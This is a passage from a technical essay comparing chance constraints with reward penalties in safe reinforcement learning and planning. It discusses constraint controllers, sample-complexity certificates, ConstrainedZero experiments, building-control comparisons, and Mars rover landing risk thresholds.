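A strict limit makes the overshoot much worse. Suppose Δ is 0.1% and an untrained policy fails in half its runs. Each update then adds about 0.5 to the sum of errors, so ten updates bring it to about 5. Once the policy stops failing altogether, each update subtracts only 0.001, so it takes about 5,000 updates to undo the first ten.

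Peng, Mu and colleagues combine the two controllers:

I ← max( I + w·e, 0 ), and λ = max( K_P·e + K_I·I, 0 ).

The proportional term reacts at once, and the sum I removes the remaining error. The factor w prevents the overshoot by keeping the worst early policies from adding to the sum. It is 0 when the failure probability exceeds the limit by more than 20 percentage points, 0.3 when the excess is between 5 and 20 points, and 1 otherwise.

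They tested this on a simulated car that earns reward for driving fast and close behind another car, whose speed varies at random. The gap had to stay above 2 metres for 40 steps of 0.1 seconds each, with a probability of at least 90% in one experiment and 99.9% in the other. Averaged over five training runs, the combined method met both limits without periodic oscillation, and it earned the most reward of the methods that met them. A penalty with K = 12 did not meet the limits. A penalty with K = 80 oscillated rapidly, especially in the 90% experiment, where the purely integral method also oscillated. In a separate test with five very unsafe starting policies, removing the factor w left the car overcautious for a long time.

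The results support the explanation, but they come from one simple task. The integral method also used a K_I of 18, compared with 0.6 in the combined method, because smaller values did badly on their own. Some of its oscillation may come from the larger value. The algorithm improves the policy using a known model of the two cars, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work without one. Even with 4,096 simulated runs per update, a policy exactly at the 99.9% limit produces only about four failures, so the estimate of e is noisy.

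The 99.9% limit also covers only four seconds of driving. If every four seconds carried an independent 0.1% risk, the car would have a 59% chance of coming too close at least once in an hour.

### Failures during training

An algorithm that learns by trial and error may also break the limit many times before it finds a good policy. If the failure probability alternates between 0% and 2% from one update to the next, the average is 1%, but half the policies exceed a 1% limit. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026), which concerns limits on averages, distinguishes "soft" violation, where safer episodes offset worse ones, from "hard" violation, which adds up only the excesses. Soft violation can be zero while hard violation grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The paper's guarantees cover totals over training, not the safety of any particular episode.

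Brázdil and colleagues let the tree-search algorithm RAlph try unusual actions during training only as far as its estimated risk stays within the limit. Early in training, however, that estimate may be inaccurate because it comes from a predictor trained on few failures. Designers therefore have good reason to train in a simulator when failures do real damage.

### One certificate for every policy

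Lu and Yi object to estimating each policy's failure probability separately, because runs of one policy don't directly provide a guarantee for another. Their Bellman distributional certificates instead use samples of individual transitions. A planner can use these samples to bound the risk of any policy, since every policy's runs are made up of such transitions.

The method requires a simulator that can start in any state and try any action. For each state-action pair, the learner draws n next states and records how often each occurs. It then forms a confidence set C(s, a), which contains every transition distribution p whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the observed frequencies is at most

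κ = [ (d₀ − 1) ln(n + 1) + ln(|S||A|/ζ) ] / n.

Here d₀ is the largest number of states that one action can lead to, and |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs. With probability at least 1 − ζ, all the true distributions lie in their sets. For 880 pairs, d₀ = 4, ζ = 0.05 and n = 5,000, κ is about 0.007. An action that never led to a particular state in 5,000 samples may therefore still lead there with probability up to about 0.7%, so the certificate covers dangers that did not appear in the samples.

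As with the rover's wear budget, the planner adds the remaining budget to the state and rounds so that errors fall on the safe side. It then works backwards as it would with a known model, except that it assumes the worst transition distribution in each set. Leaving out the rounding and the discount factor, the certified probability of overspending, q̄, follows the earlier formula with a maximum added:

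q̄(s, b, t) = max over p in C(s, a) of Σ p(s′) q̄(s′, b − c(s, a), t + 1),

where a is the policy's action and the sum runs over the next states s′. The rover with 3 units of budget overspent if its first move ended on rough ground, which had a probability of 0.3. If the samples only narrowed this down to between 0.25 and 0.35, the certificate would put the risk at 0.35.

If every true distribution lies in its confidence set, this calculation can't underestimate the risk of any policy. The guarantee therefore holds even if the planner chose the policy after looking at the data. It still holds for whichever of the 10¹²³ policies looks safest by chance, because chance affects the calculation only through the 880 confidence sets, which are already wide enough to allow for all 880 at once.

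The planner chooses the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose certified risk is at least a small margin below Δ. If no policy qualifies, it reports the problem as unresolved.

### How many samples the certificates need

Lu and Yi prove that, ignoring logarithmic and constant factors, the total number of samples needed is

|S||A| × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ].

The first term accounts for the samples needed to estimate returns well enough to lose at most ε, and the second for those needed to certify safety near the limit. The theorem compares the chosen policy with the best one whose risk, after rounding, is at least ρ below Δ, so a designer who wants to use nearly all the permitted risk needs a small ρ. Halving ρ quadruples the second term, for the same reason that a policy with a 0.9% risk was so hard to check against a 1% limit. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 and ρ =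 0.001, the two terms are 4 million and 100 million, so nearly all the samples are used to certify safety.

They also prove that any method needs both terms in the worst case, so no method can do much better on problems of this kind. The first term is the same as for a problem with no constraint. The new result grows in proportion to the number of states, while their earlier result, published with Chenye Wu in 2025, grew with the square of that number.

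The theorem relies on demanding assumptions. Each action must have only a small number of possible next states, and the designer must know a bound on that number. This excludes a drone that random wind can push to thousands of positions. The theorem also assumes a planner that can find the best certified policy, although finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard here too. Lu and Yi's result bounds the number of samples but not the computing time. The simulator is also a strong assumption, because an engineer can't put a real rover in every dangerous state thousands of times.

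### A battery on a small power grid

Lu and Yi tested the certificates on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard model of a power grid with 14 connection points. A controller charges and discharges a battery at one of these points. The state consists of the battery's charge, the time of day and the level of demand. There are 176 states and five actions, which makes 880 state-action pairs. The reward reflects operating costs, and the safety cost measures how badly the power lines are overloaded. The constraint allows at most a 15% probability that the discounted total overload exceeds 0.30. The planner chose among 145 simple policies, most of which charge or discharge the battery when demand and battery charge pass set thresholds.

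The comparison method limited the average overload to 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, which guarantees that the chance constraint holds, by Markov's inequality. It could also choose at random between policies at the start of a run. Both methods used the same confidence sets, with 60 trials at each sample size.

| Samples per state-action pair | Return with certificates | Return with a limit on the average |
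|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No policy | No policy |
| 1,500 | 4.45213 (59 of 60 trials) | No policy |
| 5,000 | 4.46376 | No policy |
| 20,000 | 4.46376 | 4.45271 |
| 1,000,000 | Not tested | 4.45489 |
| True model known | 4.46376 | 4.45525 |

With 5,000 samples per pair (4.4 million in total), every trial with certificates found the best policy that satisfies the chance constraint. The limit on the average needed 20,000 samples per pair to certify any policy.

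The difference between the two optimal returns is 0.00851, or about 0.2%. Both figures come from the true model, so the difference isn't due to sampling. Even when the model is known exactly and policies can randomise, the limit on the average excludes a better policy that satisfies the chance constraint. But the gain is tiny, so the experiment gives a grid operator little reason to prefer a chance constraint. The gain's value in money is also unclear because Lu and Yi rescaled operating costs to lie between 0 and 1.

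The gap was much larger in an artificial problem with eight decision states, each offering a safe action and a risky one. The limit on violations was 13%. With 8 million samples per pair, the certificates led to an average return of 4.400, close to the optimum of 4.404, while the limit on the average led to 3.908. A failure early in a run cost almost 1, twice the budget of 0.5. The limit on the average counted the full cost of each failure, so it allowed fewer failures than the chance constraint. The gain from a chance constraint therefore depends heavily on how far the bad runs exceed the budget.

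### Checking one learned policy on fresh runs

For randomised policies and environments without a model, Lu and Yi offer a second algorithm. It improves a policy by gradient steps, like Chow and colleagues' method, and then tests a single candidate on new runs. It accepts the candidate only if the observed violation rate plus a margin is within Δ, and otherwise reports the problem as unresolved. The test has no selection bias because the new runs were not used to choose the policy. The training has a weaker guarantee. Under several smoothness assumptions, it approximately reaches a policy that small changes no longer improve, but that policy may be far from the best.

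They tried this on the artificial problem, aiming for a violation rate of 12.3% during training to leave room below the 13% limit. Training used 168 million runs. The test took another 602,267 and gave a rate of 12.62%, or 12.79% with the margin, so the algorithm accepted the policy. Its true rate was 12.60%. The test took far more than 299 runs because the margin was only 0.175 percentage points. The accepted policy earned 4.295, about 2.5% less than the best deterministic policy, even though randomised policies can earn more than deterministic ones here.

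A test on fresh runs keeps its stated confidence only if the designer performs it once. If the designer keeps retraining and retesting until a policy passes, each attempt gives a policy that exceeds the failure limit another chance to pass by luck, even if every test uses new runs.

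## ConstrainedZero compared with tuned penalties

A designer using penalties can try different weights until failures are rare enough. Moss and colleagues compared this approach with a separate limit on the probability of failure by building each into the same planner. BetaZero, an earlier planner by Moss and others, subtracts a penalty λ from the reward when the agent fails. ConstrainedZero replaces the penalty with a risk bound Δ. Both versions used the same search settings and neural network design, except that ConstrainedZero's network has one extra output.

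### A network that estimates failure

Both planners adapt AlphaZero's design to hidden states. Each planner's network takes a summary of the agent's belief, such as the mean and spread of each state variable, and estimates the expected return and how promising each action is. ConstrainedZero's network also estimates the probability that the run will fail at some point from now on.

The planner trains the network in a loop:

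1. It simulates many runs in parallel and chooses each action by tree search.
2. For every step, it stores the belief, the search's preferences among the actions, the return from that step onwards, and a label e. The label is 1 if the run fails at that step or later, and 0 otherwise.
3. It retrains the network on the stored data and starts again.

For a predicted failure probability p, the training loss is −e ln p − (1 − e) ln(1 − p). If 3 out of 100 runs from similar beliefs fail, the average loss is lowest at p = 0.03, so the network learns to predict how often such runs fail.

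During the search, called Δ-MCTS, the planner combines the immediate risk p of an action with the network's estimate p′ of the later risk:

p + δ(1 − p)p′.

With δ = 1, this has the same form as the formula for execution risk. A smaller δ gives later failures less weight, so the formula can understate the total risk. It also treats immediate and later failure as independent, whereas an exact calculation would use the belief conditioned on having survived so far. The planner estimates F(b, a) for action a in belief b by averaging the result over all its simulated visits to that action, including visits where the search went on to explore bad actions that the agent would never take.

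The search selects only among actions whose F(b, a) is below a threshold. Apart from this restriction, it works like ordinary Monte Carlo tree search and favors actions to which the network assigns higher probability.

### A threshold that can only loosen

A fixed threshold of Δ could leave the search with no permitted action. Moss and colleagues therefore keep a separate value Δ(b) for each belief, which starts at Δ. After each update of an estimate, the planner changes it by a small step:

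- if F(b, a) > Δ(b), it adds η(1 − Δ);
- otherwise, it subtracts ηΔ.

It then moves Δ(b), if necessary, into the range between the lowest and highest F-values at that belief. If every action there has an estimated risk of at least 30%, Δ(b) rises to at least 30%, so the search can always use the least risky one. The search permits an action if

F(b, a) ≤ max( Δ, Δ(b) ).

The threshold can therefore rise above the designer's limit but never fall below it. It may also stay high after the risk estimates that raised it have fallen. Suppose early estimates put the failure probability of two actions at 30%, and further search lowers one of them to 0.5%. With Δ = 1% and the step size in the main experiments, η = 0.00001, each downward step is only 0.0000001, so the action with a 30% risk would remain permitted, and the planner might choose it for its higher return. Under the published rule, the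 threshold returns to Δ only when the search adds a new action at that belief.

The rule comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021. That method adjusts the width of prediction intervals until the true outcomes fall outside them in a chosen fraction of cases. In Δ-MCTS, with Δ = 1%, each upward step is 99 times as large as each downward step, so the steps balance when estimates exceed the threshold in one update out of 100. This balance doesn't ensure that only one run in 100 fails. If the threshold is 30% and the agent keeps choosing actions with a 25% risk, the steps can balance while a quarter of the runs fail.

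Even this balance may take a long time to reach. Without the limits on its range, Δ(b) would change over T updates by η × (number of estimates over the threshold − TΔ). The total change can't be much more than 1, so the fraction of estimates over the threshold is within about 1/(ηT) of Δ. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one percentage point would take ten million updates at a single belief. In practice, most of the adjustment probably comes from moving Δ(b) into the range of the F-values.

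Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the threshold can make the planner deviate from the target when the estimates are approximate, even though the original method is guaranteed to converge. But they argue that a fixed threshold doesn't guarantee safety either, and report that adapting it helped the planner match the target in their experiments.

### Three tasks

LightDark is a standard test in which an agent moves up or down a line and must stop within one unit of the origin. Its position readings are noisy except near a light at position 10, so it may have to move away from the goal to find out where it is. Stopping at the goal earns a reward of 100, and stopping anywhere else is a failure.

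The collision avoidance task is modelled on ACAS X, a warning system for aircraft. The agent can increase or decrease its aircraft's vertical speed by 5 metres per second, or leave it unchanged. Its reward falls by 1 for its first alert and by 1 for reversing a manoeuvre. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which the two aircraft are within 50 metres of each other in altitude when they meet. BetaZero's penalty for a failure is 100.

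In the carbon storage task, the agent injects carbon dioxide underground without knowing the exact shape of the rock that must hold it. It can drill, take measurements, change the injection rate or stop the project. It earns reward for trapped gas and loses a little for measurements, and any leak counts as a failure.

The risk bound was 1% in LightDark and collision avoidance, and 5% in carbon storage. The table gives failure rates and average returns over 100 runs, with standard errors.

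| Version | LightDark: failures | LightDark: return | Collision avoidance: failures | Collision avoidance: return | Carbon storage: failures | Carbon storage: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1 ± 1% | 13.07 ± 0.42 | 0 ± 0% | −0.74 ± 0.03 | 5 ± 2% | 2.62 ± 0.12 |
| Fixed threshold | 66 ± 5% | 27.47 ± 3.90 | 3 ± 2% | −1.00 ± 0.00 | 69 ± 4% | 6.18 ± 0.36 |
| Search without the network | 1 ± 1% | 1.86 ± 0.20 | 32 ± 5% | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 100 ± 0% | 6.87 ± 0.50 |
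| Network's preferred action, no search | 1 ± 1% | 12.88 ± 0.46 | 0 ± 0% | −0.86 ± 0.02 | 6 ± 2% | 2.45 ± 0.11 |
| Network's return estimate only | 72 ± 5% | 28.00 ± 4.51 | 16 ± 4% | −0.20 ± 0.04 | 38 ± 5% | 4.27 ± 0.30 |
| Network's failure estimate only | 80 ± 4% | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 0 ± 0% | −1.62 ± 0.08 | 0 ± 0% | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The returns include no penalty for failure, so a version that often fails can still have a high return. The version that uses only the return estimate succeeded in 28% of LightDark runs and had a return of 28.00, which is what an agent would get by stopping immediately on the chance that it was at the goal. ConstrainedZero's return of 13 suggests that it first took many steps to locate itself, during which discounting reduced the reward. In collision avoidance, a return of 0.00 means that the aircraft never gave an alert, so about a third of these encounters end in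 a near collision when the aircraft does nothing.

With a fixed threshold, the planner failed in 66% of LightDark runs, although its rule looks stricter. Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed constraint doesn't take the outcomes of the agent's actions into account. Their scoring formula may be a more specific cause, because it gives every action over the threshold a score of 0. If all actions are over the threshold, they tie, and the search no longer distinguishes a small risk from a large one. This could easily happen early in training, when the failure estimates are poor, and the network would then learn from the resulting runs.

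The failure estimate was also unreliable by itself. In LightDark, an agent that looked one step ahead and used only this estimate failed in 80% of runs, possibly because it reached beliefs that were rare in the training data. In carbon storage, the agent using only this estimate never failed, but its return was zero, so it apparently stored nothing.

Searching before each action, instead of taking the network's preferred action, improved the return in collision avoidance from −0.86 to −0.74. In the other two tasks, the gain was no larger than the statistical error.

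### Meeting the target without a penalty sweep

On LightDark, Moss and colleagues ran BetaZero with penalties from 10 to 1,000, including the standard value of 100. They report that BetaZero performed well, but that they had to try this range to find a suitable penalty. ConstrainedZero was given a target failure probability of 1%, and its measured failure probability was 1%.

A penalty is hard to choose in advance here because it has to balance the risk of stopping against the reward lost by waiting. In an invented example, an agent would stop in the wrong place with probability 2% now or 1% after one more step, and γ = 0.95. Stopping now is worth 98 − 0.02λ, and waiting is worth 0.95 × (99 − 0.01λ), so the agent waits if λ is above about 376. If a worse sensor lowers the risk only to 1.5%, the agent waits only if λ is above about 770. With a chance constraint, the designer could leave Δ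 at 1% in both cases.

The measured failure rates agree with the targets in all three tasks, but 100 runs are too few to measure the rates precisely. The true rate could be as high as 5.4% in LightDark, 3% in collision avoidance and 11% in carbon storage. The standard error for collision avoidance is zero only because no run failed.

ConstrainedZero also needed some tuning. Moss and colleagues tried several values of the step size η on LightDark and found that larger values loosened the threshold faster, raising both returns and risk. They chose 0.00001 for its stability. Much like a penalty weight, η can trade safety for reward, and the designer can't tell from its value what the failure rate will be. But the same value worked in all three tasks, even though their rewards are on very different scales.

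Moss and colleagues also say that the planner may need more computing resources than existing POMDP planners, because it has to train a network on many parallel searches. They designed it for large problems with long horizons, and leave tasks with several kinds of failure to future work.

### Beating the penalty curve

Moss and colleagues also report that ConstrainedZero did better than BetaZero's whole curve of failure rates and returns in LightDark, with less variation in both. This claim is stronger than the claim that ConstrainedZero met its target, but it rests on one task and one risk bound. In collision avoidance, they compare the two planners only during training, where ConstrainedZero met the limit earlier. They report no results for BetaZero in carbon storage. No one else seems to have published a replication of the comparison.

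Theory also makes the result surprising. The best policy for each penalty lies on the upper edge of the convex hull, and policies that only a limit can select, like route B in the three-route problem, lie below it. If both planners had found exact optima for the same measures of return and risk, ConstrainedZero could have beaten the curve only where the sweep left a gap between penalties.

A finer sweep might therefore have removed the difference. Discounting could also explain some of it, because it shrinks BetaZero's penalty for late failures but not their effect on the failure rate. The limit may also have made the problem easier to learn, which would be a practical advantage, though one that might disappear with a better learning algorithm. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

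### A penalty and a limit in building control

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that separates the effect of the formulation from the effect of learning. It studies heating and ventilation in simulated buildings, where every room must stay within a comfortable temperature range. This requirement applies to the predicted temperature at each step, so it isn't a chance constraint.

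The same planner treated the requirement either as a hard limit or as a penalty with weight w for each degree outside the range. If it could not meet the hard limit, it first minimised the violation. The score, where lower is better, combined discomfort with a weight of 0.6 and energy cost and carbon emissions with weights of 0.2 each.

| Treatment | Score on 30 training scenarios | Score on 48 unseen buildings |
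|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, w = 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, w = 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty, w = 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty, w = 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

The penalty weight that did best in training, 10,000, did 3.9% worse than the hard limit on average on the unseen buildings, and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. Chen and colleagues explain that the shadow price of comfort varies with the building and the climate. A weight above every shadow price avoids this, and a weight of 100,000 matched the hard limit everywhere.

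A very large penalty works here because it applies only outside the permitted range. BetaZero's penalty also applies to failures that a 1% limit would allow, so raising the penalty doesn't reproduce the limit. A designer could avoid this by penalising only the part of the failure probability above Δ, but would still have to choose Δ.

The hard limit was better only because the score valued comfort highly. The shadow price was about 0.15 in the units of the score, a quarter of the weight on comfort. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores with a comfort weight of 0.06, the best penalty beat the hard limit by 1.8%, and with a weight of 0.006, by 28%. A planner with a hard limit wastes money when the requirement costs more to meet than it is worth.

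They also trained neural network policies in three ways: with a fixed penalty, with a penalty that grew while discomfort was too high, and with a projection that replaced each action with the nearest one predicted to be comfortable. The table gives the average loss on held-out scenarios.

| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Adjusted penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 61.4 |
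| 400,000 | 49.9 | 46.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 | 37.8 | 40.0 |
| 3 million | 47.1 | 28.0 | 57.2 |

The fixed penalty was well above the shadow price, so it had the same optimum as the hard limit, but the policy trained with it never learned to keep the rooms comfortable. This supports the idea that ConstrainedZero's advantage over BetaZero could come from learning. However, the projection, the method closest to ConstrainedZero's action filter, got worse with long training, as energy use and emissions rose while discomfort stayed low. Chen and colleagues haven't identified the cause. The last two rows are averages of only two training runs per method.

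### Other comparisons since 2025

In most other recent tests, the constrained method is itself a penalty whose weight the algorithm adjusts during training. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that this method still combines reward and cost linearly, so it shares the convex-hull limitation of a fixed penalty. These tests mainly compare the effort of finding a good weight.

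In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next weight, 2.15, gave at least 75%. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adjusted penalty, 15 reached the target. Accuracy was 84% with the adjusted penalty and 74% with the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

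Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep might have found a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. In another task, where a network could use at most half of its parameters, a systematic search for the weight took seven training runs. Adjusting the penalty during training added only about 2% to the time of a single run. The time saved matters if a run takes days, but hardly matters if it takes seconds, as it did for the classifier.

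A small fixed penalty can also have nearly the same effect as a large one. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), agents lost reward for entering lava. With one common way of combining the rewards, the smallest penalty weight tested, 0.01, already brought lava visits close to their minimum, so a designer willing to accept a moderate number of visits couldn't have achieved that with any of the larger weights.

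A large penalty can also make learning harder. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) trained agents to collect data and then reach assigned end points. Over 30 training runs per method, the agents needed an average of 18 steps with an adjusted penalty, 28 with no penalty for missing the end points, and 106 with a large fixed one. Only one large penalty was tested, so the result is weak evidence about a carefully tuned one.

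Tuning a fixed penalty can be enough to keep a robot within its limits. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk quickly without tilting too far. A fixed penalty chosen by grid search kept the robot within its limits throughout training. The paper's own method, which adjusts the weights automatically, had almost no violations and matched the speed of a robot trained for speed alone.

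## Whether a separate safety limit is easier to interpret

The claim that a separate safety limit is easier to interpret is about the objective. A safety objective is interpretable in this sense if a person can tell from it what probability of failure the designer allows, check whether the agent stays within that limit, and change the limit with a predictable effect. People usually call a neural network interpretable when they can work out how it reaches its outputs. A chance constraint doesn't help with that, and ConstrainedZero's network is as opaque as BetaZero's.

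By this standard, "at most 1% of runs may fail" looks better than "subtract 345 for each failure". The argument for the limit rests on four claims: Δ has a meaning of its own, people who set safety requirements already use such numbers, the numbers can be checked against outcomes, and a designer can change the safety requirement without changing the task.

### A number that doesn't depend on the reward scale

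Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designers should specify safety separately from the task, and that constraints are the natural way to do it. Engineers already constrain systems to keep them away from hazards. With a penalty, the designer has to choose a trade-off between safety and the task, and can't check before training which trade-off will give the desired level of safety. The agent learns dangerous behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large.

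A limit of 25 on an arbitrary cost is no clearer than a penalty of 25. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) mention an earlier experiment in which researchers first had to train an agent without limits to find out what costs were typical. In their own work on video game characters, Roy and colleagues avoid this step by setting the cost to 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not. The average cost is then the frequency of the behaviour, so the designer can choose a limit between 0 and 1 and know what it means before any training. They add that some policy must be able to satisfy the limit and that the limit must actually restrict the agent.

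Their frequency is a share of time steps, however, not the probability that a run fails. A character that may spend 1% of its time in lava could spend ten steps there in every run of 1,000 steps, which would make its execution risk 100%. Both numbers are easy to read, but a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge the agent's risk.

The designer of a risk bound must also decide what counts as a failure. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, every unsafe step has a cost of 1, so in one task touching a fragile vase counts as much as entering a dangerous area. A designer who used penalties would have to decide how much worse one is than the other. With a single limit, the designer only has to decide whether vases belong in the failure set F, but that decision can matter more than the choice of Δ. The owner of a household robot may not mind if it breaks a cup in 1% of runs, but nobody should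 use a robot that injures someone in 1% of runs.

The designer can answer this objection by setting several limits, such as 5% for broken cups and 0.01% for injuries. Ray and colleagues' simulator, Safety Gym, supports this by reporting a separate cost for each kind of hazard. Each limit is then easy to read, and the robot can't offset an injury by breaking fewer cups. But severity varies within each kind of failure. A bruise and a broken leg count equally toward the injury limit unless the designer separates those too.

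Ray and colleagues discuss the broader criticism that constraints only move the problem, because designers can make mistakes in them just as they can in rewards. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn constraints. They also conjecture that constraints will transfer better between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building. This is a reasonable argument for keeping constraints separate from rewards, but it doesn't help when the designer leaves a danger out of F. A run in which that danger occurs then counts as a success, and the reported failure probability doesn't reflect it. A penalty for the listed failures would also miss the danger.

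### Probabilities in mission requirements

Space engineers were setting limits on probability before anyone proposed putting them into an on-board planner. Knocke, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, in *Mars Exploration Rovers Landing Dispersion Analysis*, explain how they calculated the numbers behind the 91% and 96% thresholds for Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004. Engineers divided each landing site into types of terrain. For each type, they simulated how often the lander would stay within the limits of its design, then combined the results:

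Pr(within limits) = Σᵢ Pr(landing on terrain i) × Pr(within limits on terrain i).

For Spirit, the probability of staying within limits was 97.6% on the cratered plains, which covered nearly all of the likely landing area. It was 89.4% on rougher "etched" terrain and zero in areas the engineers classed as not survivable. Just before entry, the overall probability was 97% for Spirit and 99% for Opportunity, both above their thresholds.

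The comparison with the threshold was one of several factors in deciding whether to correct a spacecraft's course. The thresholds came from a March 2003 review, where the project also selected the landing sites, though Spirit's was provisional. So mission planners could discuss acceptable risk months before launch, using a number that didn't depend on how they valued the science.

But even these numbers are easy to misread. The 91% minimum for Spirit applied to a calculation that assumed the hardware and software would work as designed, so the true probability of surviving the landing could be lower. It could also be higher, because a lander can survive outside its design limits, and because the engineers counted every landing in a large fresh crater as a loss although they expected many to be survivable. Knocke and colleagues' number therefore has a precise meaning, but readers need to know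 the definition of failure and the assumptions behind it to interpret it correctly.

Later mission studies kept this kind of limit. Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram, in *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, analysed a concept for a 2018 Mars rover by minimising its driving distance while keeping the probability of mission failure within a limit the user chooses. Moss and colleagues say that aviation and finance also often state requirements as target failure probabilities, and they call chance constraints "intuitive for users to define" for this reason.

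A risk limit can still be misread when its units are familiar. A 1% risk per mission gives a 63% chance of at least one failure over 100 independent missions. An agency that launches a rover every few years might accept that risk, but a delivery company with 100 runs a day would average one failure a day. A target of one failure per million flight hours allows about one failure per 100,000 flights if each flight lasts ten hours. Kuwata and colleagues' model covers both the landing and the drive, whereas Spirit's threshold covered only the landing, so the same percentage would be a stricter requirement in the model.

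With a penalty per failure, the designer doesn't have to choose a period over which to count failures. If losing one rover is as bad as losing 345 units of reward, losing two is as bad as losing 690. However, an operator can't tell from the penalty how many rovers to expect to lose in a year.

### Checking the limit

Once a designer has stated a failure probability, other people can compare it with what happens. They may need a lot of evidence, since it takes about 300 runs without a failure to support a limit of 1%. Spirit landed only once. The engineers estimated a 97% chance of success, but a safe landing would still have been very likely if the true chance was 91%, so the landing was almost no evidence of which figure was better.

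Measurements taken during a run can reveal more than whether it succeeded. *Spirit's landing more dramatic than first thought* (Harwood, 2004) reports that Spirit's parachute opened at an altitude of 4.6 miles, about a mile lower than expected. The mission counted as a success, but this measurement gave engineers a reason to re-examine their model of the descent.

Before a landing, the check depends on the model. A dust storm peaked on Mars in December 2003, and new observations led the engineers to update their atmospheric model. Counting only uncertainty about the atmosphere, they now had a region 59 kilometres long where Spirit would land with 99% probability, up from 38, although the spacecraft and its target hadn't changed. Knocke and colleagues also gave the estimates for each type of terrain an uncertainty of about two percentage points, even assuming that their models covered the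 conditions on the day. A planner can therefore satisfy a limit of 0.1% in its own calculations when nobody knows the risk to within 0.1 percentage points.

People can also influence the measurements. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) discusses California's requirement that developers of self-driving cars report how far their cars travel per "disengagement", when the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A more cautious safety driver takes over more often, which shortens this distance. The same caution may prevent collisions and so increase the distance per collision. Knox and colleagues suggest using both measures together. Someone who saw only one could conclude that a car had become safer or more dangerous when only its safety driver had changed.

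A penalty weight by itself can't be tested this way, because it doesn't predict how many failures will occur. Ayton and Williams point out that a planner using penalties can't guarantee a risk limit unless it also calculates the policy's failure probability. But a designer could calculate and publish that probability, and an observer could then test it in the same way as a risk bound. The chance constraint's advantage is that the designer has to commit to an acceptable probability before seeing which policies are available.

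### Changing safety without changing the task

Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to control several behaviours with penalties. A simulated character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time, and keeping its energy above zero 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a new agent for every combination.

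| Requirements | Combinations of weights | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well on the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well on the task |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three requirements and did well on the task |

The designer knew the three required percentages from the start but couldn't easily turn them into weights. Changing one weight could also affect the other behaviours, so a weight that worked for one requirement might not work after the designer added another. The grid was coarse, though, and a good combination may lie between the values tested. The experiment also measures how hard weights are to find, which isn't quite the same as how hard they are to understand.

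Changing a limit doesn't always have a predictable effect either. If Δ falls from 1% to 0.5%, the designer knows that the new policy may fail in at most 0.5% of runs, assuming the planner and its model are correct, but not how much reward will be lost. In the Mars landing, tightening Δ to 0.1% made the planner choose a different target, with a risk of only 0.016%. If a limit isn't restricting the agent, changing it slightly has no effect. Raising Spirit's threshold from 91% to 92% would have made no difference, because the spacecraft's estimated probability was 97%.

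Ray and colleagues also argue for a limit because safety requirements usually have a point beyond which going further doesn't make the system usefully safer. For example, once a robot stays far enough from a wall, moving it further away brings no benefit. This argument is less convincing for failures that always do harm. Reducing deaths from 1% of runs to 0.5% is an improvement, but a chance constraint with a 1% limit gives the agent no reason to make it.

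Where a limit does restrict the agent, it also implies a price for each failure, called the shadow price. Suppose a company runs two fleets of delivery robots, each with a 1% limit on the probability of failure and 10,000 runs a year. In the city, the company could prevent ten more failures by giving up $1,000 of income, or $100 per failure. In the mountains, accepting ten more failures would bring in another $50,000, or $5,000 per failure. Although the two limits are identical, the company gives up fifty times as much income to prevent a failure in the mountains as it would in the city. Allowing ten more failures in the mountains and ten fewer in the city would leave the total unchanged and earn the company another $49,000.

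The company may have a good reason to keep the limits equal if the robots sometimes hurt bystanders, because people in the mountains could object to bearing more risk so that the company can earn more. A limit can work as a promise to each group, and a promise of 1% is easier to explain than a calculation that balances one group against another. This reason is much weaker if only the company's own robots are at risk.

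The two Mars rovers had different thresholds. An estimate of 93% would have been above the threshold for Spirit but below the one for Opportunity, although both missions were to deliver the same kind of rover. Knocke and colleagues don't explain the difference, but Spirit's site was more dangerous. Even a landing certain to come down on the plains had only a 97.6% probability of staying within limits, compared with 99.3% at Opportunity's site. A course correction may therefore have improved Spirit's chances less. If so, the thresholds could differ even if both rovers were valued equally, but a reader couldn't tell this from the percentages.

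### When a price is easier to understand

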